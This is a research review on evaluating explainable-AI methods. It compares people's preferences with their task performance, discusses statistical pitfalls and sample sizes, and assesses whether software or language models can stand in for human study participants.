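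But longer explanations don't always increase trust. Pafla and colleagues also tested written explanations, and participants trusted the AI less with ChatGPT's explanations than with short extracts from the passage. They judged 67.5% of answers correctly with either type of explanation. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's wordiness reduced trust, though the texts also differed in other ways. Participants could read the passage themselves, so they may have had less reason to rely on how expert an explanation sounded.

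### Noisy measurements

Noise weakens the correlation between preference and performance, as it may have done in Chen and colleagues' study, because it makes each measure vary more without making them vary together. If a measure's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Suppose the true correlation between preference and performance is 0.6, and the measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. On average, researchers will observe

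0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.27.

Squaring the correlations shows that preference actually accounts for 36% of the variation in performance but appears to account for only 7%.

Performance scores are often unreliable because participants answer few questions. If answers to different questions correlate at 0.1 on average, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, is 0.47 for an eight-question test and 0.78 for a 32-question test. If the preference ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the longer test would raise their observed correlation with performance scores from 0.29 to 0.37.

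Researchers who know the reliabilities can reverse the calculation by dividing 0.27 by √(0.5 × 0.4), which gives 0.6. But this also magnifies the uncertainty. With 100 participants, an observed correlation of 0.27 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.44. After correction, the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be weak or nearly perfect.

Noise can also make low scorers look overconfident. Someone who gets one question out of eight right has probably been unlucky, so she may seem to overrate herself even if she knows her usual ability. In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people with little skill overestimate it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes part of this effect to this kind of regression to the mean, though researchers disagree about how much.

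Random noise can make a positive correlation appear negative in a particular sample, but a large, repeatable conflict between preference and performance needs another cause. Better reliability also doesn't help if the questions are about the wrong thing, as Schuff and colleagues suspect they were in earlier questionnaires.

### Explanations that are too similar

A correlation also shrinks when the explanations hardly differ in quality. Suppose quality affects ratings and performance equally, and each measure also contains noise with a standard deviation of 1. If quality has a standard deviation of q, the correlation between the two measures is

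q² ÷ (q² + 1).

This is 0.50 for a varied set of explanations (q = 1) but only 0.08 for a set of similar ones (q = 0.3), even though quality matters just as much to people in both cases. This may be one reason why Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation among four explanations of the same question, all written by two related models.

Adding terrible explanations to a study would raise the correlation between preference and performance, but the higher correlation might not help a designer. People may dislike nonsense and perform badly with it even if their preferences don't predict which of two good explanations would help them more. The correlation is most useful when it is measured on a set of explanations as varied as the one the designer is choosing from.

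### Different correlations answer different questions

Researchers can correlate preference with performance across cases, people or methods of explanation. As with the invented interfaces earlier, the answers may point in opposite directions. In this example, also invented, the cause is that some cases are easier than others:

| | Average rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, easy cases | 5 | 85% |
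| Method A, hard cases | 4 | 55% |
| Method B, easy cases | 4 | 95% |
| Method B, hard cases | 3 | 65% |

With either method, people give higher ratings in the cases they predict better, and the correlation between rating and accuracy across all four rows is 0.45. Yet people prefer method A, which has an average rating of 4.5 against 3.5 for method B, even though they predict better with B, at 80% accuracy against 70%. Easy cases raise both ratings and accuracy, which creates a positive correlation unrelated to which method is better.

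Something like this happened in Pafla and colleagues' study. When the AI's answer was right, people rated the explanation as more helpful and judged 95% of answers correctly, compared with 52% when it was wrong. So helpfulness and performance were positively related across questions. But people who found the explanations more helpful tended to perform worse, with a correlation of −0.26. Across methods, people performed best with the highlights they found least helpful, though that difference could be due to chance.

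A designer choosing one method for everybody needs to compare the average results for each method, and there are usually only a handful of these averages, however many people took part. Correlations across cases are more relevant to software that chooses among several explanations of the same output, provided that researchers compare explanations of the same case. To personalise explanations, researchers need to know whether each person does better with the method they prefer, so each participant has to try more than one.

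### A reversal or a failure to detect agreement?

To establish a reversal, researchers must show that people prefer one explanation but perform better with another, and that neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The physics experiment meets this standard, but the medical students' results show that the reversal doesn't happen in every classroom.

The comparison between human highlights and integrated gradients does not establish that preference and performance disagree. People clearly found the human highlights more helpful, but they were 9 points less accurate with them. That difference is uncertain by about 10 points either way, even if every judgement is treated as independent, so people might do anywhere from 19 points worse to about a point better with the highlights they prefer.

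More data could settle the matter. If the true difference is 9 points, researchers would need about 350 judgements with each kind of highlight, rather than roughly 120, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need still more because one person's judgements aren't independent. They should also decide beforehand the smallest difference in accuracy that would matter in practice. If that is 3 points, and a larger study puts the difference between −2 and +2, people's preference makes no practical difference to their accuracy. If the interval runs from −10 to +10, the study hasn't shown whether preference and performance agree.

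To interpret a correlation, researchers also need to know how reliable the measures are. They can have people rate the same explanations twice and answer enough questions to compare their scores on two halves of the test. If both measures are reliable and the explanations vary in quality, noise is not a good explanation for a correlation close to zero.

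## Can software stand in for the participants?

Studies with people are slow, and each added explanation makes them more expensive, so researchers usually test only a few explanations. Some researchers have built software to produce the outcomes instead. One kind predicts stated preference, such as the rating a person would give an explanation. Another simulates performance by attempting the task a participant would have done. Each kind has the weaknesses of the outcome it imitates and may also imitate that outcome inaccurately.

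### Predicting ratings

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, trained a program to predict what people think of explanations of image classifiers. To get training data for their benchmark, PASTA, they applied 20 explanation methods to 1,000 images. Some methods produced heatmaps, and others listed concepts (recognisable properties that the classifier had detected). Twenty-four people rated the results, with five answering six questions about each explanation, for about 633,000 ratings in total.

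The program uses a large existing model to convert an image with its heatmap, or a sentence listing the concepts, into a list of numbers. A small neural network then predicts a rating from these numbers and the name of the image's category. The researchers tested the program on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data. For each question, the table shows how well the ratings from the best of four versions of the program correlated with the most common rating among the five people. The last column shows the same correlation for a single person's ratings.

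| Question about the explanation | Program | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain this category? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can it be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Could people of any background understand it? | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| How much did it change after a light change to the image? | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| How much did it change after a strong change to the image? | 0.22 | 0.79 |

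The last column probably overstates how well people do, because each person's own rating helped to determine the most common one. Even so, the program is a mediocre substitute on the first two questions and a poor one on the rest.

The researchers also compared the program's scores for three methods with results from another program that imitates human heatmaps. Both rankings put the same method last, but the top two are in opposite order. The researchers call the rankings consistent, although two random rankings would agree on last place a third of the time.

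A perfect version of PASTA would still measure only preference. Like the human raters, the program gets no information about what the classifier computed, so it would give a heatmap of a wolf's face the same rating whether the classifier had relied on the face or on the snow behind it.

Kazmierczak and colleagues showed what can happen when software optimises such a score. They modified RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and favours the versions in which the classifier remains most confident. Their version weighted each one by

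λ × predicted human rating + (1 − λ) × classifier's confidence.

When λ is 1, the classifier drops out of the formula. The heatmaps then highlighted some regions for no good reason and left out others. The researchers warn that such explanations may not be useful.

Researchers can also skip the training and ask general-purpose language models for ratings. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 14 language models and 216 people rated five styles of explanation for film recommendations. Both groups rated the same style lowest by a wide margin. Among the other four, the models put the people's fourth-ranked style first and kept the other three in the same order. The two rankings therefore agree on three of the six possible pairs, which is no better than chance. But the people's average ratings for these four styles ranged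 only from 3.49 to 3.63 out of 5, so the people's ranking might change in another sample.

The language model that wrote the style of explanation people liked best had no information about the viewer or the recommendation system, so it made up the viewer's tastes. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor language models reliably notice such inventions. A language model that imitated these participants perfectly would have chosen the same made-up explanations.

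### Training a program to do the task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), introduced SimEvals, a method for simulating participants' performance. They trained a small machine-learning model, which they call an agent, on the information a participant would see, together with the correct answers. They then tested the agent on new cases. If the agent did much better with one explanation than with another, they predicted that people would too.

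In one task, people saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, and had to say whether a pricing model would raise the price if the item were longer. Some also saw a score, computed by one of three methods, for how much each measurement contributed to the price. Each group had 20 people, who practised on 15 items with feedback and then did 15 without.

| Scores shown | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
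|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The agent correctly identified LIME as the most helpful method. In two other tasks, predicting a model's output and spotting errors in its training data, the explanations that helped the agent most also helped people most.

But the agent's 99.7% accuracy shows only that LIME's scores contain the information needed to answer. People given the same scores were 30 points less accurate, and the researchers think many but not all of them learned to use the scores. The task was also unusually simple. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* reports that people in pilot studies struggled with three or more measurements, so the final version used two, although more might even have helped the agent.

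An agent trained on correct answers is also hard to mislead. If an explanation always pointed to the wrong answer, the agent would learn to reverse it and score 100%, while people who trusted it would score 0%. SHAP may have misled people in a milder way. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of people who saw its scores runs from about 35% to 48%, entirely below the 50% expected from guessing. In the pilot studies, many people had assumed that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more, which doesn't follow. The researchers shortened their instructions to discourage this assumption, but some people may still have made it.

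An agent's failure doesn't prove that an explanation lacks useful information either. In the task about errors in training data, one agent design was right only 57.9% of the time with SHAP, but 99.5% of the time when the agent was trained on 4.5 times as much data.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests. That seems right, provided that researchers don't read much into small differences in the agent's performance. The agent did slightly better with SHAP scores than with no scores, while people did worse with them.

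### Language models that bypass the explanation

A language model can stand in for a participant without special training, but it has already learned a great deal about most tasks. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that a model can score well by using this prior knowledge instead of the explanation.

They asked four language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. In the fullest version, the language model saw the names of the possible categories and 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and explanations. It then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. Other versions left out the explanations, or both the explanations and the examples. The classifier misclassified half of the texts overall, a precaution Hase and Bansal also took with people.

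The explanations made little difference. With three of the language models, descriptions of the concepts the classifier used generally raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Free text had no reliable effect, and lists of important words helped significantly with just one model. With the fourth model, Llama 3.1, accuracy was lower with every kind of explanation.

Poché and colleagues found several signs that the language models were doing the classifier's job instead of predicting its output, so the small gains do not necessarily mean that the explanations were uninformative. In the clearest case, language models given only film reviews and the category names identified the true category more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier's output only about half the time.

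On several other sets of texts, the category names alone were enough to match the classifier more than 70% of the time. Someone who always gave the true answer would score 50%, so the language models must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%.

They knew nothing about this classifier, so they presumably found the same texts confusing and made the same mistakes. Balancing right and wrong outputs therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

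Adding examples and explanations also left most answers unchanged, with different versions of the test producing the same answer 77% to 90% of the time. In one set of biographies, the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One explanation method described the main concept for dentists with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against being a dentist. Average accuracy was 71.2% with each method. Telling the language model to reproduce the classifier's output, even when the model disagreed, generally reduced accuracy.

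The researchers acknowledge that none of this proves the language models ignored the explanations. Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, which would make sense if the models relied on them when their own knowledge was not enough. People did not take the same tests, so we don't know whether they would have gained more.

*ConSim* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had proposed replacing the category names with labels like "Class_0" so that a language model couldn't answer by classifying the text. But an explanation can reveal what the labels mean. To show how much this matters, Poché and colleagues added a fake method whose only "concepts" were the category names, so that it linked Class_0 to "surgeon", for example. This method contains no information about how the classifier works, yet accuracy with it was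 2.2 percentage points higher than with the best real method they compared and 13.8 points higher than with no explanation. When the category names were visible, the fake method added just 0.2 points.

The researchers recommend including the fake method as a control, so readers can see how much a language model gains just from decoding the labels. Removing the names from explanations wouldn't be enough, since a phrase like "performs operations" reveals the surgeon just as well. The researchers also suggest using more of the classifier's mistakes, choosing tasks language models can't already do, and reporting results separately for each of several language models.

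All four language models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning step by step. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at classifying the texts without them, so it isn't clear whether the problem would shrink or grow.

### Useful to a model

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, compared people's opinions of explanations with how useful the explanations were to software. They trained two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to explain answers to questions. One was trained only to write explanations, while the other was also trained to judge the answers. Three of the researchers rated 200 explanations from each version. The team also tested how well a third model, BERT, could pick the right answers using the explanations.

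On a set of common-sense questions, the raters found valid reasoning in 28.5% of the explanations from the version that only explained, but in 10.7% of those from the other version. Yet BERT answered 46.0% of the questions correctly with the first version's explanations and 46.8% with the second's, compared with 33.8% without explanations. The paper's title is broader than its evidence, because on a second dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, the two versions differed little in ratings or usefulness, and BERT did better without any explanations.

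"Utility" in that title means utility to BERT, and people might not benefit in the same way. One question asked how an archaeologist felt when he saw artifacts he knew were fake, and the proposed answer was "painful memories". The less popular version of GPT-2 wrote that someone afraid of "being embarrassed is called a bad person". The researchers suggest that the word "embarrassed" might help BERT by hinting at a better answer, but a person would more likely find the sentence confusing.

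BERT also needed training to use such explanations. When the researchers trained it only on explanations written by people, both sets of GPT-2 explanations made it less accurate than having none. The experiment shows that ratings can fail to predict what helps a particular program trained in a particular way, but it is weak evidence about what helps people.

### Checking a substitute against people

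Before researchers replace people with software, they should check that it ranks explanations in the same order as people do, though it doesn't need to match their exact scores. The SimEvals agent, for example, was far more accurate than people but still identified the best explanations.

The check should cover enough explanations, and they shouldn't differ too obviously in quality. A random ranking of three explanations has a 1 in 6 chance of matching the human ranking, while a random ranking of five has a 1 in 120 chance. Even with five, one terrible explanation can make agreement look better than it is, as it did with the film recommendations. To judge whether a mismatch matters, researchers also need to know how well two groups of people would agree.

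Agreement among several language models does not replace this check. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between two language models' ratings of how trustworthy explanations were, but no significant correlation between any language model's ratings and people's. The study was probably too small to rule out a moderate relationship, since even the highest correlation with people, 0.50, was not significant. Three of Poché and colleagues' language models gave the same answer about 85% of the time, perhaps because they all used the same shortcut.

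Researchers can test people and language models on the same material, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* did. Reusing a published study is cheaper but riskier, because a language model may have seen the results in training. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this risk in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, which replaced the participants in a 2023 study with language models. The best of the seven models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical conclusions. All seven did best on questions about predicting an AI's output and worst on questions about confidence.

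New questions also test whether a language model responds to a question's meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that small changes in wording that greatly changed the meaning made language models' answers diverge from people's.

An even better test is to make predictions first and then collect the human data. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed an automatic score for how easily people can tell what a unit in an image model detects. The score correlated well with existing human results. A workshop version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that the researchers also validated the score's predictions in a new experiment with people.

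Software that stands in for participants should also perform differently when the explanations change. Researchers can test this by running it with the real explanations, with none, and with explanations shuffled so that each is paired with the wrong input. If its accuracy barely changes, it isn't getting its answers from the explanations.

Ideally, people should see the shuffled explanations too. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, even random highlights produced most of the improvement in people's performance. Software that improved only when the important words were highlighted would pass the tampering test but greatly overstate how much the choice of words matters to people.

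All this checking requires human data, so a substitute saves money only if researchers then use it for many similar explanations. For simple tasks, running the study may be easier. Chen, Johnson and colleagues paid their 80 furniture participants $2.50 each, or $200 in total.

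## Which outcome should a study use?

Researchers who test explanations on people often measure opinions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* covers 82 studies, most of them with medically trained participants. Its lists show how many studies measured each quality:

| Quality | Studies |
|---|---|
| Trust | 29 |
| Usefulness | 27 |
| Understanding of the model's behaviour | 24 |
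| Performance at the task | 23 |
| Intention to use | 15 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Reliance | 2 |

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* classifies trust, usefulness, intention to use and satisfaction as parts of the user's experience. Going by its lists, 52 studies measured at least one of these, and 40 of those 52 did not measure performance. Leaving out performance can be reasonable when the question is whether doctors would accept a tool. But 50 of the review's 82 studies concerned decision support, where the main question is usually whether doctors decide better.

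Outside healthcare, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that user studies typically measure task performance, whether people know when to trust the model, or self-reported understanding and trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) covers 90 studies, of which 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires and 30 used interviews or observation. Suh and colleagues found that some papers only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether a method was explainable. Thirteen of the 128 papers they examined did not say how many people took part.

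### From the claim to the outcome

Researchers can choose an outcome by working backwards from what they want to say at the end:

1. Write down the claim that the study should support.
2. Name the user, the task and the alternative to the explanation.
3. Choose a primary outcome that would probably come out badly if the claim were false.
4. Add a second outcome for what the first one misses.

Suppose an estate agency wants to claim that its agents catch more of the model's bad prices before publishing a listing when they see the table of contributions from the apartment example than when they see the price alone. The study should measure the share of bad prices that agents correct. It should also record how often they change good prices, because the first measure misses the harm done by an agent who changes every price. Satisfaction can't test the claim, because agents could love the table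 and still let every bad price through. Prediction error can't test it either, because someone who correctly predicts a bad price may not realise that it is bad.

The table applies the same reasoning to six common claims.

| Claim | Primary outcome | Comparison condition | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find it easier to follow | Choice between two explanations | Another explanation of similar length and tone | People respond to style |
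| People will adopt it | Share who still use it after several weeks, when use is optional | The model without the explanation | People try it only because it is new |
| People can predict the model | Change in prediction error on new inputs | The same examples without explanations | People predict the truth, or the explanation contains the answer |
| People can choose the better model | Selection accuracy | Test scores and sample outputs alone | Researchers pick cases where the better model looks more sensible |
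| People catch its errors | Share of wrong outputs that people reject, minus the share of right ones they reject | The model's output alone | The study has too few wrong outputs |
| People decide better | Decision performance, in money or another unit that matters | The model's output alone | Error rates or stakes differ from real ones |

Stated preference is the primary outcome only for the first claim. It is a reasonable early sign of adoption, but what people do is better evidence. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that fraud analysts were more confident with LIME's explanations than with the model's score alone. Yet the analysts referred a similar share of purchases to a senior analyst (2.6% and 2.2%), so the added confidence doesn't seem to have changed their decisions.

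It is hard to measure how well participants catch errors. *ExCritique* (2026), which tests a tool for inspecting explanations, counts the potential issues that participants raised, but acknowledges that these are participants' judgements and not verified errors. Participants can score higher on such a count by raising more issues, even if the issues are not real errors. Researchers can avoid this by including errors they already know about.

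Counting only how often people accept wrong advice has the opposite problem. Jessica Hullman points out in the comments on one of her blog posts that this measure penalises people for sensible bets. Someone who is less accurate than the AI and can't tell which of its answers are wrong should accept all its advice, but doing so would give them the worst possible score for overreliance.

A useful outcome is the difference between how often people reject the AI's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones, because people who accept everything and people who reject everything both score zero. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, people who saw examples rejected 63% of the AI's wrong answers and 22% of its right ones, a difference of 41 points. People who saw rules rejected 48% and 19%, a difference of 29 points. The examples therefore seem to have made people better than the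 rules did at telling good advice from bad, and not just more suspicious.

### What each control rules out

A group without explanations shows how well people do with what they already know. In a study of decisions, this group should still see the model's output, as the control group did in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). That group also provided the baseline when participants later had to predict the AI's answers.

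The comparison group may need more than the output. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had language models turn numerical explanations of an energy forecast into prose. They then had language models judge how large the forecast's error was, by choosing one of four ranges:

| What the judges saw | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and input data | 35.8% | 3.33 |
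| The same, with numerical explanations and test scores | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| All of this, with the prose | 39.2% | 3.92 |

Adding prose to the numbers had no significant effect on the judges' confidence or accuracy. The middle row shows that the numbers alone made the judges more confident, and perhaps slightly more accurate, by about as much as the numbers and prose together. Without that row, these gains would seem to come from the prose. The judges weren't people, so this is only weak evidence of how people would respond, but a human study would need the same numbers-only condition.

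A placebic explanation can rule out the possibility that any explanation would have had the same effect. It can also reveal whether the questions contain clues to the right answer. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which would be more accurate. In one version of the task, people who saw bar charts of random numbers were right 60.2% of the time, though guessing should give 50%. The researchers suspect that these people chose the model with the smaller error on the screen, which was the right answer to six of the ten questions. People who saw real explanations from SHAP were right 69.5% of the time, almost 20 points above chance but only 9 points above the placebo.

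A study needs enough cases where the model is wrong to show whether an explanation helps people or only persuades them. If the model is right in every case, an explanation that persuades people to accept everything will produce perfect decisions. With 20 cases and a model that is right 90% of the time, each participant sees only two errors. Adding errors gives better data on how participants respond to them, but may make participants more suspicious than real users would be. Some cases should also be unlike the model's training data, since models are often unreliable on such inputs. In another of Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, prose explanations seemed to make the judges worse at flagging unreliable forecasts for these inputs.

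### Order, feedback and choosing an outcome afterwards

When the same people try several explanations, the order can affect the results. The fraud analysts decided faster with the random explanations than with TreeSHAP's, which they had seen earlier. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the random ones. With only three analysts, the researchers couldn't give each explanation to a different group, but they could have started each analyst on a different one.

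With more participants, researchers can avoid most of this problem. In *CoAX* (2026), each person saw only one kind of explanation, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from another kind. Everyone predicted the AI's answers both with and without the explanation, in random order.

The timing of preference questions matters too. In Chromik and colleagues' loan experiment, people rated their understanding one point lower after they saw their test results. In the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, participants saw their error and bonus after every test answer and gave ratings at the end. Those who made larger errors were less satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39) and thought the explanations had helped them less (−0.32). The ratings may therefore partly reflect how pleased people were with their scores.

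Researchers who want to know what people think of the explanation itself should collect ratings before telling participants how their decisions turned out. If real users will get that feedback, ratings collected after it are probably a better guide to whether they will keep using the explanation. Every group should get the same questions where possible. The earlier fraud study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), included questions about relevance and usefulness only in the conditions with explanations, so the answers had no baseline.

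Researchers should also name the primary outcome before they collect any data, ideally in a public registration. If they test five independent outcomes and the explanation affects none of them, the probability of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%.

In the fraud experiment, a late choice would have let the researchers present LIME as either the best explanation or the worst.

### Why preference looks cheap

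In Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment, 62% of people preferred one kind of explanation and 38% the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of that size at the 5% level, researchers need

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.62 × 0.38))² ÷ (0.62 − 0.5)² = 134 people,

each of whom makes one choice. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Now suppose that an explanation raises accuracy from 65% to 70%. With a separate group for each condition, researchers need

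(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.65)² = about 1,370

independent responses per condition, or 2,740 in total.

Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people a study needs but increases the number of responses, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each person answers m questions and the correlation between one person's answers is r, researchers must multiply the number of responses they would need if all answers were independent by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, so they need about 3,980 responses per condition, or about 200 people. Even with unlimited questions per person, they would need about 137 people per condition.

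Studies also need a variety of questions. Dinu and colleagues found that differences between their ten questions mattered more than almost anything else they measured. Adding participants doesn't help if everyone sees the same ten unrepresentative questions. Arora and colleagues gave five groups of participants different test reviews, so that their results wouldn't depend on just a few reviews.

A large effect on performance, however, can be detected with about as few responses as a preference. If an explanation raised accuracy from 38% to 62%, researchers would need only about 64 responses per condition, or 128 in total, slightly fewer than for the preference. The difference in sample size arises mostly because the preference is a large effect and the change in performance is a small one. People can have strong preferences between explanations that barely affect their performance, so researchers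 who want a clear result on a small budget will be tempted to measure preferences.

This can also make the two outcomes appear to disagree. Suppose both effects are real and a study has 150 people. Half of them answer 20 questions with one explanation and half with the other, then everyone sees both and picks one. On the same assumptions as before, the study has an 84% chance of detecting the preference but only a 40% chance of detecting the gain in accuracy. If the two results are independent, about half the time the researchers will find a significant preference and no significant effect on accuracy. They may wrongly conclude that people like an explanation that doesn't help them.

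Few researchers seem to do these calculations. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88.2% gave no reason for their number of participants. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88.1% reported no calculation like the ones above. A newer study, *SimXAI* (2026), follows good practice by measuring both the accuracy of people's answers and which of two chatbots they preferred, but it justifies its 30 participants by citing earlier studies of similar size, which may also have been too small. In the healthcare review, about half of the quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer. If 16 people each make one choice, researchers have a 9% chance of detecting a 62% preference.

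### When the outcomes conflict

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, faced a conflict of this kind. Eight professionals marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. An AI helped them either from the start or only afterwards, as a check on their own work. Checking afterwards produced more accurate counts of the disruptions, which matter most for diagnosis. Getting help from the start was faster, and most participants preferred it. (With eight people, even a preference of seven to one would narrowly miss significance.)

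One option is to choose the design with the best performance, which here is using the AI as a check. This makes most sense when mistakes harm someone other than the user. A patient with a sleep disorder, for example, gains little from her technician enjoying the work. But a busy clinic may skip a slow check that its staff dislike. Researchers can allow for this by making the check optional in the study.

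Another option is to use preference to choose between explanations that perform equally well. This is sensible, but researchers first have to show that any loss of accuracy is smaller than they would accept for an explanation that people like better. If they would accept a loss of 5 percentage points, and people are right 70% of the time with both explanations, they need about 1,320 independent responses per condition for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger loss. They would need about as many to detect a 5-point gain, so this approach doesn't make the study cheaper.

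Shymanski and colleagues tested their ratings for equivalence, counting averages within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale as equivalent. By this test, useful and placebic explanations led to equivalent satisfaction with the program (p = 0.048). For ratings of how well the program explained things, the researchers could show neither a difference nor equivalence. Such inconclusive results are common in small studies and should not be treated as evidence of equivalence.

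When a study combines accuracy and preference in a weighted sum, the winner can depend on arbitrary choices. Suppose people are right 80% of the time with explanation A and 76% with B, while 35% prefer A and 65% prefer B. With equal weights, A scores 57.5 and B scores 70.5, and A wins only if accuracy gets more than 88% of the weight. Suppose the same people had rated the explanations from 1 to 5 instead, and A averaged 3.8 and B 4.1. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, these ratings are 70 and 77.5, and A wins if accuracy gets more than 65% of the weight. If accuracy gets between 65% and 88% of the weight, the winner therefore depends on which question the researchers asked. Adding outcomes together works better when they share a natural unit. For example, a clinic can convert extra minutes into wages, but it has no obvious way to measure a technician's satisfaction and a missed diagnosis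 in the same unit.

Researchers can also report both outcomes without naming an overall best system. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) recommend this because averaging scores hides which qualities an explanation has. They compared ten real question-answering systems, which also cited the facts behind their answers, and five artificial ones. One real system ranked third for usability but last on a measure of how well its answers matched the facts it cited.

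To rank systems without weighting the measures, they propose putting a system in the top group if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. They then remove that group and repeat the process to find the next group. In the sleep study, both ways of using the AI would be in the top group, since one was more accurate and the other was faster and more popular.

However, the top group can become too large to be useful. When Schuff and colleagues applied the method to six measures from their human study, eight of the 15 systems tied for first. One of the eight was an artificial system that gave random answers alongside the correct supporting facts. The researchers warn that using too many measures can put every system in one group, and that a system can get into the top group by doing well on a single measure.

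A research paper should usually report both outcomes, since readers will have different uses in mind. It should give the primary outcome first, then the size of each difference with its confidence interval, and should say whether each result shows a difference, a tie or neither. For a designer who has to pick one explanation, the most defensible rule is to set a minimum level of performance, drop every explanation below it, and choose among the rest by preference and speed. The minimum should be high for diagnosing a sleep disorder and can be much lower for recommending a film. Software that chooses a new explanation for each decision, like the balanced assistant in Silva and colleagues' driving simulator, can apply a similar rule each time.
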